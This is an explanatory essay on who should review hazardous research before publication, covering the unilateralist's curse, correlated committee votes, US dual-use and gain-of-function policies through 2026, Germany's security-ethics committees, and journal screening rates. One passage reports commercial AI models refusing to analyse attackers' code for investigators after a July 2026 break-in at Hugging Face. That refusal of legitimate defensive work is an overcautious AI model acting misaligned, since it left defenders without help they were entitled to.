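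It is harder to show that the curse has done damage in real cases. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism. Only four governments were thought to have known it, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. The case has the structure of the curse, but nobody can directly observe the true value of the release, and Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge. Their example of a clear mistake is Thomas Austin's introduction of a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

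### When a committee's votes count for less

The 3% in the table depends on members making independent mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Errors in real committees are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot doesn't make votes statistically independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods, and misleading evidence they share misleads many of them at once.

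If half of the variance in each member's error comes from a shared source, such as a flawed experiment all five have read about, the majority wrongly approves the harmful release about 11% of the time instead of 3%. A single judge still errs 16% of the time, so the vote lowers the error rate by about 5 percentage points instead of 13.

Shared training can do more damage than shared evidence if it biases every member in the same direction. If all five members come from one field and overvalue release by half a standard deviation, each errs 31% of the time. The majority errs 17% of the time, slightly more often than one unbiased judge. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat such optimism as a separate problem from the curse, since it can mislead even an author who has no rivals. They also note that majority voting tolerates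 some correlation between votes, so a committee can still be useful when its members aren't fully independent.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that many expert panels decide from shared evidence. The NSABB did so, at least in part, in March 2012, when its 18 voting members read the same revised manuscripts and heard the same speakers. Osterholm's complaint about the choice of speakers was therefore more serious than a complaint about one biased member, because a majority can outvote one member, but voting doesn't protect against a one-sided briefing that every member heard. A new member who brings different evidence adds more to such a body than another with the same background.

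### The case against outside review

Outsiders know less about the work than the authors do. Selgelid argues that government censors may lack the expertise to judge a study's scientific importance, and that their occupation probably leads them to favour security, just as scientists' occupation leads them to favour science. Bostrom and colleagues note in their draft that outsiders can't judge dangerous information without knowing what it is, and that telling a large group amounts to releasing it. Each additional reviewer who reads the method also increases the risk of a leak.

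A small panel that reads the work in confidence avoids most of this, and it can question the authors without giving them a vote. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland proposed independent peer review by people with scientific and security expertise, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). Both kinds of expertise are needed because the mousepox authors understood the virus but couldn't know who held smallpox stocks, and an intelligence officer would have had the opposite problem. The objection still applies where only the authors' direct competitors understand the work, because any expert the panel consults will have a stake too.

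Review is also slow. The board received the H5N1 papers in autumn 2011, and the journals published them the following May and June. For a software company with an unpatched flaw, a half-year delay could be very damaging. A review body can work to a deadline, as the new US one is meant to, and it can spare most researchers the delay by taking few cases. Delay can also be useful when it gives others time to build defences, though this justifies waiting only while somebody is building them. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that computer security researchers commonly hold back a discovery for this reason.

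Committee members also have to worry about blame. Everyone will know who approved a paper that later helps a terrorist, but probably nobody will ever find out that a blocked paper would have led to a vaccine. Members who understand this will demand a margin of safety. In the model, suppose each of five members votes for release only if they estimate its value at more than +1. The majority now approves only about 1 in 10,000 releases that are truly worth −1, but it also blocks half of those truly worth +1.

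So far, though, the American bodies have been lenient. The NSABB cleared the 1918 flu paper unanimously and reversed itself on H5N1, and the panel that reviewed NIH's projects let almost all of them proceed. These bodies had close ties to the funders of research, which may explain their leniency, and a fully independent regulator might be stricter. It would help to require such a regulator to record what is lost by each refusal and revisit the decision later, so that there is some evidence about the effects of blocking the work.

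The blame problem is part of a broader worry about conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, argues that people who defied the majority have done far more good than harm, and that social pressure already discourages them enough. Its examples include Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised the same difficulty, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that the curse may have helped in the past only because it offset excessive deference to authority. Science now rewards originality, so that deference may have faded.

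Neither side has counted the good and bad unilateral acts, so the historical argument can't settle much. The forum post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says the potential harms are widely understood and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. Dangerous biology fits this exception less well than it might seem, since the mousepox researchers meant well and were surprised by their result.

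Secrecy can also protect whoever already has the technology. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting AI research could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over it. Letting developers decide makes this problem worse, because they can cite the risk of misuse without having to prove it. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some critics suspected a publicity strategy. Whittlestone and Ovadya see established review institutions as a way to stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

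That benefit depends on what the body can look at. If a developer has to submit only what it wants to release, the body will never see a result that the developer keeps secret for commercial reasons. Someone outside the developer would need a way to ask for it. A review body staffed by the leading companies could also shut out newcomers more effectively than any one of them could alone.

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers in another country may publish anyway. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep work on the nuclear chain reaction secret, but other physicists made and published similar discoveries. For AI, *Beyond the Binary* describes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as mainly pursuing open-weight releases, and Mistral in France as committed to them partly for reasons of national sovereignty. No international body can overrule these companies.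 In biology, *Antipodal Biosecurity?* (2014) argues that the WHO lacks the resources and the will to govern dual-use research, so each state has to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to national law may only shift the unilateralist's curse from individuals to countries, since the country most optimistic about a release will then permit it.

Still, having fewer independent deciders reduces mistakes. If agreements between countries cut their number from five to two, the chance of a wrongful release in the example would fall from 58% to 29%. A reviewer can also check the claim that someone else will publish. It may be true of a language model that several companies are a few months from matching, but it is less convincing for an experiment that only a handful of laboratories could perform. Authors racing to publish are badly placed to judge this impartially, and if each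 assumes that the others will release their work, they will all release it.

If a substitute really is coming, the reviewer has to ask whom a restriction would delay. In Commey's model, if defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and a capable adversary needs three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives a defender only an 11% chance of finishing first. These numbers are illustrative, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured the real ones. But restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, its investigators found that commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' code. The investigators finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

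Commey also explains why this doesn't settle the matter in favour of release. A well-funded state may get a substitute quickly, so withholding does little to slow it. But unskilled opportunists, who are the most numerous attackers, may have no other route, and withholding may stop them altogether.

### Which cases belong to whom

Authors should keep the decision when a mistake would be small or when someone else can catch it later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of drug development are designed to find such dangers. Most research is like this, and sending it to an outside committee would add delay for little benefit. Authors can usually withhold work without anyone's permission, but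 an outsider should review the decision if the author profits from the secrecy.

An institution is better placed to decide when the question depends on local facts, such as who has access to a sample or whether an experiment resembles one that has caused trouble before. It can also bind its own staff, which removes the risk that one co-author will release what the others want to withhold. But its stake in the work makes it a poor final judge, and the Swiss study suggests that its biosafety officers may overlook a misuse risk. It is therefore more useful for sorting cases than for approving the hardest ones.

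Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of enormous harm, for weakly regulated fields and for new technologies, where society has no safeguards in place. His example of the first is gain-of-function flu research, and he complains that the researchers, when challenged by critics, tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Cases like these should go to an outside body, particularly if the release is irreversible, if several teams hold the result, or if the risk depends on classified information. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly calls for independent risk evaluation before anyone releases the weights of an AI model suspected of being able to help create weapons of mass destruction.

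The body must also be able to reach most of the people who could release the result. If it can't, it may still be worth consulting for its expertise, but it won't solve the unilateralist's curse. At a commercial AI developer, an internal committee adds little independence, so the hardest cases will either go to an outside body or stay with people who work for the same company as the authors.

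## Finding the work that needs review: institutional committees and journals

A review body can judge only the work that reaches it. The H5N1 papers reached the NSABB because a few people became worried about them, and nobody knows how many comparable manuscripts raised no concern. To avoid relying on chance, a body needs a trigger, which is a rule that sends work to review, and someone to apply that rule.

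### Lists, outcomes and declarations

The easiest trigger to apply is a list of agents and experiments. A clerk or a computer can check whether a project uses a listed virus, and two universities will usually get the same answer. But a list contains only what its writers thought of. The 2012 US list of 15 agents left out the mousepox virus, even though the Australian mousepox paper was one of the three controversial papers behind the Fink report. A list of agents alone also flags harmless work on famous pathogens, so the US government required a project to match a listed experiment as well, though each added condition lets more hazards through.

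The alternative is to define the work by its possible outcome, whatever organism it involves. The NSABB took this approach in 2007, when it proposed the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC). As *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts, the board meant research that one could reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, uses a broader definition for biology, which includes research that might cause harm through accidental release. Definitions like these can cover a virus that nobody has listed, but they require someone to predict what an experiment will produce and how others might use it, and reasonable people will disagree about those predictions.

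Whichever rule applies, someone has to notice that a project meets it, and in most schemes that person is the researcher. Self-declaration takes little effort and can happen before the experiment starts, and the researcher knows the project better than anyone. The NSABB's 2007 proposal had researchers make the first decision about whether their work qualified. The board expected few cases to qualify, so it thought the task would take researchers little time.

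The survey by Greene and colleagues suggests that many researchers have never thought about misuse. *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes one remedy, a web-based tool that life scientists can use to assess the dual-use potential of their own work. Such a questionnaire may help researchers who are unsure, but it is much less useful with those who would rather not find out, because declaring dual-use work leads to paperwork and delay.

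### The US rules from 2012 to 2026

The government had not yet officially responded to the NSABB's 2007 proposal when the H5N1 papers arrived in late 2011. It then moved quickly, issuing a policy on March 29, 2012 that required federal agencies to review the research they funded for projects that combined any of 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, with any of seven kinds of experiment. The policy required risk management only for those projects that also met the broader definition of DURC.

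A second policy, in September 2014, extended the duty to the institutions where the research takes place. They had to set up institutional review entities (IREs) and check their own projects for the same agents and experiments. The reason given in the official notice (Federal Register, 2014) was that institutions know their own research best, which is true, but they also stand to lose the grant.

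The government added a separate framework in 2017 for experiments that make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. It applied to pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and it had no list of agents. A flu laboratory might therefore have to check whether a project used a listed agent under one policy and predict how the pathogen would affect people under another.

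By then, working microbiologists had criticized the approach. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) argued in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the concept of dual use had failed at its main purpose of clearly identifying research that might need more scrutiny.

In May 2024 the government merged these policies into one that covered a broader set of pathogens and toxins, as the University of Illinois Chicago tells its researchers in *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. Universities had a year to prepare. The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. The replacement came in July 2026.

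The United States Government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy's seven outcomes closely follow the seven experiments in the older policies. The main change is that it replaces the list of agents with almost any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing. Research qualifies as dangerous only if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of the outcomes and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

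Research counts as potentially dangerous if it could produce the same outcomes and consequences. Relevant experts must expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", so one that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The government gives no number, so one committee may call a 2% chance trivial and another may not. The new definition would have covered the mousepox experiment if the researchers had foreseen the result. They hadn't, so the original proposal might still have passed as harmless, and the duty to stop and report unexpected results would have mattered more than the first check.

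The policy largely exempts purely computational research, so it normally covers an agent designed with software only once a proposal includes plans to make it. A biological design model or dataset would therefore not reach an IRE by this route, however useful it might be to another laboratory.

### From attestation to audit

Under the 2026 policy, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, is the first to decide whether a proposal meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and must attest to the answer in writing before applying for federal money. The institution must also attest that somebody has evaluated each proposal, and one of its officials certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

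If the research may meet the definition, the investigator has to involve the IRE before applying. The IRE must have at least five members, all with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such work. The government encourages institutions to add people from the local community and from the biosafety committee. The investigator and the IRE write an initial risk-benefit analysis, which goes to the funding agency. The agency reads the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for cases the investigators missed.

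If the agency is still interested in the project, the investigator and the IRE write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, and the agency sends both to the ITPRB, the new federal review body. The plan must change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and the government states that the plan is not for carrying out such research. The plan also sets out safeguards, which may include cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and notice to journal publishers before the team submits a manuscript.

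Once the project is funded, the IRE must check at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan and that the plan still suits the research. The agency must approve any change to the plan. If the work becomes riskier than expected, the investigator must halt it and tell the IRE and the agency.

Most proposals will presumably never reach an IRE, because their investigators will attest that the definition doesn't apply. The ITPRB "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of these negative attestations each year, which would also permit it to audit none. Even if it audited the full 25%, three out of four wrong attestations would go unchecked, and the auditors could recognise the rest only if the proposal itself revealed the hazard.

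An investigator who deliberately makes a false attestation, or fails to recognise and report dangerous results, risks losing federal funding, but this penalty is unlikely. Declaring a doubtful project is certain to delay it, because it must go through two rounds of risk assessment and then the ITPRB's review, while the investigator competes with rivals who declared nothing. An investigator who is unsure whether a project needs review therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't. A larger audit would help, as would a fast, informal way to ask the IRE for an opinion.

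The IRE's members must have no conflict of interest, yet they write the assessment "in conjunction with" the investigator whose project they are assessing. They need the investigator's technical knowledge, but helping to write the case for a project may make it harder for them to oppose it. One fix could be for the investigator to supply the facts and for the IRE to write its judgement alone.

None of this has been tested in practice yet. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their IREs, but the policy contradicts itself about which institutions need one. One passage applies the duty to institutions that propose or support research with dangerous potential, and another applies it to every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. The second reading would require a new committee at many colleges that will never have a case to review. Agencies are due to issue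 guidance by mid-November 2026, which could resolve the contradiction. Until that guidance is issued and the review system exists, the executive order's suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force.

### How American committees have performed

American institutions have had IREs since the 2014 policy, so there is some evidence about the older version. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024) reports a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals from March and April of that year, with 520 respondents who worked in the United States. The results suggest that a project's chance of review depends partly on where it takes place.

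About 52% of respondents at academic institutions said their institutions reviewed experiments that the 2014 policy did not cover, such as those on pathogens outside its list of 15, compared with 28% at commercial institutions. The gap was wider between small and large biosafety teams, as 20% of respondents from one-person teams reported such reviews, compared with 56% from teams of five or more. Two universities could therefore both comply with the policy even if only one had a committee review the same experiment on an unlisted virus.

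Staff also had limited time for biosecurity, which covers theft and misuse. About 70% of respondents spent at least three-quarters of their working time on biosafety, which is mainly about preventing accidents, while only about 7% spent that much on biosecurity.

The survey can't show that hiring more staff would improve review. Institutions with larger teams were also more likely to conduct DURC, so they may have hired the staff because they had more dangerous work to check. About half of those invited took part, and they were describing their own workplaces. The survey also didn't test whether committees reached the right decisions. That would require outsiders to read the same proposals and compare their answers with the committees'. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* lists the lack of information about review outcomes among the problems with the whole approach.

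Funders' counts are easier to find, and they are very small. The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, has screened grant applications for misuse since 2005. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it had flagged three proposals for extra scrutiny by the end of 2006 and judged that, on balance, none was of concern. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both because the science wasn't good enough. These numbers are low for a period when the US government spent billions of dollars on biodefence research, much of it in fields where one would expect hazards.

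### Germany's committees for every discipline

Germany's system covers a much broader range of research but gives reviewers much weaker powers. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked research institutions to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by their German initials as KEFs. The committees' remit covers any scientific work, including AI and engineering as well as biology, that someone could misuse to harm life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Research is "of concern" if someone could misuse it directly and the damage could be significant.

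Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 such committees or comparable bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. About a third of those institutions rely on a single commissioner instead of a standing committee. Some institutions share a committee, as 15 Bavarian universities do. Researchers whose projects carry significant risks are supposed to ask for advice before they start. The committee then gives an opinion, but the researcher remains responsible for the decision.

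Four surveys found that the committees had discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and had given flatly negative advice on nine of them. That is roughly one case per committee in eight years, though the true number is higher because the surveys missed many committees. In the latest survey, which covered 2022 and 2023, contact persons replied from institutions with 59 of the 122 committees. They reported at least 30 projects, all handled by 11 committees. Most committees may therefore get almost no practice. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert warn that institutions often have no way to keep the expertise a committee acquires.

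The results for those 30 projects are incomplete, but committees cleared at least seven without conditions and 11 with conditions, and they advised against two. Some of the conditions would have been useful in the H5N1 case. One was that researchers experimenting with potentially pandemic pathogens should bring any risky results back to the committee before publishing them. Another committee recommended a higher biosafety level than the state authority had required. The committees took between one week and three months, so review doesn't have to be as slow as it was for Fouchier and Kawaoka.

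Because their remit was broad, the committees reviewed work that no list of pathogens would cover. Of the 30 projects, at least six were in engineering, two in computer science and seven in biology. The contact persons didn't give a field for the other half. But many of these cases depended on who the partners were. One committee partly discouraged a project to develop simulation software because the American and Chinese companies involved had close ties to the military. The two projects that committees rejected outright were an energy project that looked like arms development and a collaboration with Chinese researchers known to work with their country's military. Sixteen committees also discussed export controls.

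These are legitimate questions, but they need different expertise from the question of whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. In the report's preface, the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina warn against overburdening the committees with new tasks. Germany may soon move some of this work elsewhere. The Wissenschaftsrat (2025), which advises the German federal and state governments on science policy, announced a national platform for research security, planned to launch in autumn 2026.

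Self-declaration has the same weakness in Germany as in the United States. Researchers who have never heard of their institution's committee will not ask it for advice, and contact persons estimated, on average, that their committee's visibility within the institution was below 50%. A quarter of them put it below 30%.

### What journals have found

Journals are the last place to stop a hazardous finding before it becomes public. In 2003, 32 editors, mostly at American journals, agreed on voluntary guidelines for changing or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports the early results. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) after the guidelines took effect, editors sent three for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biological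 submissions between 2005 and 2008. Its editors identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason.

ASM has one of the more thorough systems. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how its 16 journals screen manuscripts. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and the names of pathogens and toxins on a federal control list, and staff work through a set of questions about possible misuse. The editor-in-chief reads anything that either check flags, and may consult a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. At the time of the case study, ASM had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial.

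Few journals had anything comparable when the H5N1 papers arrived. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports that, of the 155 life sciences journals that responded to a survey, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term. Coverage has since improved, and roughly half of the top life sciences journals now have a relevant policy, compared with 22% of the top AI journals.

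The law partly explains the lack of refusals. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* cites a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of fundamental research should be either openly published or classified. With no legal option in between, editors have almost always published flagged papers in full, including the hazardous details. They have usually asked the authors for more detail about safety precautions and often added an editorial on the scientific value of the work. Some publishers claim stronger powers. Springer says it will decline a manuscript if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit, and that it may retract or remove one it has already published, though by then readers may have copies.

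The United States Government's 2026 policy adds little pressure, leaving stricter review to each journal's discretion. If a journal advises authors to identify such research in their cover letters, they must describe their precautions, any restrictions on information that came with their funding, and the status of the IRE's review. Otherwise, the policy gives them no general duty to tell the editor that an IRE has been monitoring the project. Journals could close this gap by adding one question to the submission form.

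A journal's review comes too late to contain hazardous methods that an author has already posted online. Many biologists now post preprints, which are manuscripts that anyone can read before a journal has reviewed them. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. The large servers bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv screen everything, but they don't all check for the same things. Publishers and editors raised the problem of preprints bypassing journal review with the World Health Organization in September 2025, according to the meeting report, and also discussed the lack of an agreed definition of dual-use research.

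### What a screen misses

The journals' low counts could mean that hazardous manuscripts are rare or that the journals fail to spot them, and it's impossible to tell which from the counts alone. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which 10 are hazardous. Its screen catches 80% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive 8 hazardous manuscripts and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the manuscripts they review are hazardous. The other 2 hazardous manuscripts go through to publication.

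| Hazardous manuscripts caught | Harmless manuscripts wrongly flagged | Total sent to reviewers | Hazardous ones among them | Hazardous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 108 | 8 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,008 | 9 | 1 |

Most of the manuscripts sent to reviewers are harmless because harmless manuscripts are so much more common. The screen in the last row correctly classifies 90% of both hazardous and harmless manuscripts, but it would send reviewers about 900 more papers than the first screen to catch one more hazard. That might be worthwhile if the hazard were a pandemic virus and each check took ten minutes, but it would overwhelm a committee that needs a month for each case. A body should therefore decide how many cases it can read before it decides how sensitive its trigger should be. It can also have one knowledgeable editor quickly check the flagged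 papers before they go to the full committee, as ASM does.

The Nature group flagged about 4 in every 10,000 manuscripts, but nobody knows how many were hazardous, so this rate doesn't show how many hazardous manuscripts its editors missed. If 10 in every 10,000 were hazardous, the editors must have missed at least 6 of them, whereas if only 1 in 10,000 was, they may have caught them all.

An auditor can test whether the screen works by reading a random sample of the manuscripts it let through, but when hazards are rare, the sample has to be large. In the example, 2 of the 9,892 unflagged manuscripts are hazardous. An auditor who read a quarter of the unflagged manuscripts, the largest share of negative attestations the ITPRB may check, would read almost 2,500 and have only a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two. Finding neither would therefore be weak evidence that the screen works.

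An easier test is to slip in manuscripts that experts have already judged hazardous and count how many the screen flags. A publisher or funder could do this every year with a few dozen invented or historical cases, kept under tight control. Published screening records don't show what share of hazardous manuscripts gets flagged, which is 80% in the example, but this test would give a direct estimate.

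A second screen also helps if it works differently from the first. If an institution and a journal each catch 80% of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%, or fewer than one of the 10 hazardous manuscripts. If both search for the same list of pathogens, they will miss the same papers, and the second check will add almost nothing. An institution that relies on its researchers' declarations therefore gains more from a journal that reads manuscripts for possible outcomes than from one that only asks for another declaration.

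## Setting up the body: members, independence and legal power

Whoever sets up a body to review flagged research must decide who appoints its members, who pays for it, what the members may read and whether its decisions are binding. The United States has made these choices several times, with different results.

### The federal panel on enhanced pathogens

Under the 2017 framework for potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight, usually called P3CO, an HHS panel considered a proposal's risks, its benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely before HHS funded it.

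According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH had referred only four projects to the panel by July 2025. Three became acceptable for funding only after changes or cuts, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the panel recommended changes but found no safer way to answer the same scientific question.

The small number of referrals has at least two possible explanations. A committee within NIH's infectious disease institute decided which proposals needed the panel's review. Researchers whose proposals it identified could go to the panel, remove the experiments that required review, or submit a new proposal. Some may have dropped risky experiments to avoid the panel, in which case the framework reduced risk without adding to the panel's caseload. But the committee may have failed to refer proposals that its own institute wanted to fund.

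Outsiders can't tell which happened, because HHS has published so little. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to tell the public more about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. GAO also found that HHS agencies had reported the outcomes of their dual-use reviews to the White House, including measures taken or proposed to reduce risk, but had not made this information public. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said nothing required them to publish it.

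GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open about such research once a new policy was in place. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a panel's explanation of why an experiment is dangerous could help an attacker. But publishing the number of refusals and describing the reviewers' expertise would not reveal any methods.

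### What the new federal body will do

The July 2026 policy replaces P3CO with the ITPRB, a single review body for the whole federal government. The ITPRB can ask for information beyond the risk assessment and mitigation plan it receives, and its recommendation is due within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that could compromise security, business secrets or personal information.

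An agency head can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days, after consulting the president's science and national security advisers. The research must be critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared public health or agricultural emergency, and its potential benefits must exceed its potential risks. The reviewers are also supposed to weigh those benefits and risks as part of their assessment, so they will have a third of the usual time to test a judgment the agency head has already made.

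The annual report would address part of GAO's complaint, but the policy does not require it to include reasons or votes, or to show whether the agency followed the advice. If it contained only totals, outsiders would know little more than they do about P3CO.

The ITPRB's remit covers funding proposals but not publication. It could have examined Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments before they began, but would have had no say over their manuscripts. It can affect publication only indirectly, through a risk mitigation plan that might, for example, require researchers to notify a journal before submitting a paper.

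The policy also leaves open many questions that the NSABB's charter answers, as the table shows. The ITPRB is supposed to write its own charter, which could fill the gaps.

| Design choice | NSABB, 2024 charter | ITPRB, July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The health secretary | Not specified, but the funding agencies set up the body |
| Length of term | Up to four years | Not specified |
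| Who sits | Up to 25 voting experts, plus officials without a vote | Officials and subject experts |
| Who calls meetings and sets the agenda | An NIH employee | Not specified |
| Quorum | A majority of voting members, not counting anyone recused | Not specified |
| Estimated annual cost | About $191,000 | Not specified |
| Public record | Open meetings and votes, unless the secretary closes them | An annual report |

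### Who appoints and removes the members

The "independent third party" in the ITPRB's name is a third party to the researcher and the university, but not to the funder. The agencies that want to pay for the research will set up the body, and its members may include government officials. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify whether working for the agency that wants to fund a project counts as one. The ITPRB must "provide the names" of its members, but the policy does not require it to make them public.

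Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, who asks what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table".

Long, staggered terms are a common way to protect members from political pressure, but they don't work if an official can end them early. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, serve staggered six-year terms to prevent complete turnover. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that all 22 members received emails on April 24, 2026, dismissing them immediately and without explanation.

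Congress could better protect a review body by allowing its members to be removed only for misconduct or neglect of duty. It could also divide the nominations among several institutions, such as the health department and the National Academies, so that no single official could fill every seat. These safeguards would make it harder for an official who disliked a decision to replace everyone who had made it, though they would not guarantee good judgement.

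### Expertise, conflicts and secret information

The ITPRB's members are supposed to cover a wide range of fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The required expertise leaves out scientific publishing and export controls, both of which the NSABB's charter suggests. The omission makes some sense for a body that reviews funding proposals, but one that reviews finished work would need both. The NSABB's plan for the H5N1 papers failed partly because of export law.

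Even well-chosen members can make inconsistent decisions if they interpret the rules differently. The ITPRB will write its own criteria, and RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges federal agencies to adopt an objective, transparent framework that both experts and AI systems could apply. Clear criteria would help applicants predict a decision and help auditors check it. But Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praises the policy for leaving room to judge borderline cases, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. Written criteria, with a duty to explain each departure from them, would provide some predictability and some room for judgment.

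When members recuse themselves because of a conflict of interest, a small board can be left with very few people to decide a case. The NSABB's charter does not count recused members towards its quorum. Under that rule, if two members of a five-person board stepped aside, a quorum would be a majority of the remaining three, or two people. A body that covers a narrow field should therefore have substitutes ready, or one member's opinion may decide the case.

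Security clearances also make reviewers dependent on the government, because only the government can clear them to see classified information. Officials could keep a critic out by refusing a clearance, and they choose what a briefing includes. The July 2026 policy gives intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies "an opportunity to share information" with the ITPRB, but does not require them to do so. Reviewers could protect themselves by submitting questions in writing and recording which ones the agencies left unanswered. Such a record might have helped settle the disagreement between Osterholm and Patterson about whether the 2012 security briefing was any good.

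### Staff, money and meetings

The NIH web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* reproduces the board's charter, which the health secretary approved in April 2024. Under the charter, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, prepares and approves the agenda, and may adjourn a meeting when doing so is in the public interest. Osterholm complained in 2012 that NIH staff shaped the agenda, and the charter still gives them the power to do so. It does not state that the board's chair may call a meeting or add an agenda item.

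The board's estimated cost in its charter is $147,127 a year, including members' pay and travel, plus $43,539 for staff support. The staff support covers about a fifth of one employee's time, or roughly 400 hours a year. That may be enough for an occasional policy discussion, but the working group on the H5N1 papers alone spent hundreds of hours in discussion.

The ITPRB could need much more staff support if it audits as many of researchers' negative attestations as the policy allows, which is a quarter of them. If agencies received 10,000 attestations a year, the ITPRB could audit 2,500. At half an hour each, this would take 1,250 hours, about three times the NSABB's annual staff support. The policy sets no budget for these audits. If the funding agencies pay for them, the agencies can limit how closely the ITPRB checks their work without changing its formal powers.

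Officials can also weaken a body by not calling meetings. The expected frequency in the NSABB's charter is about three meetings a year, or about 21 from 2018 through 2024, but NIH lists only five. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, counted 15 meeting days across nine Food and Drug Administration advisory committees in 2025, a 63% reduction. A charter could prevent this by letting a set number of members call a meeting.

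The best voting rule depends on whether wrongly withholding research or wrongly publishing it would be worse. Either way, the body should publish the vote count and the minority's reasons. The NSABB did so in 2012, and its 12–6 vote showed the uncertainty over Fouchier's paper more clearly than a recommendation alone would have.

### Neither federal board is working normally

Federal agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the ITPRB. By early December they did not appear to have published a charter, a member list or an announcement that it had started work. The law firm Jones Day (2026) did not mention a working review body in its November 17 summary of the policy for clients, but the summary was short and might have left it out.

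Delay would not be surprising. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement arrived more than ten months late. While it was overdue, Britschgi (2025) reported in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that biosafety advocates feared the administration was backtracking. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear in the meantime whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

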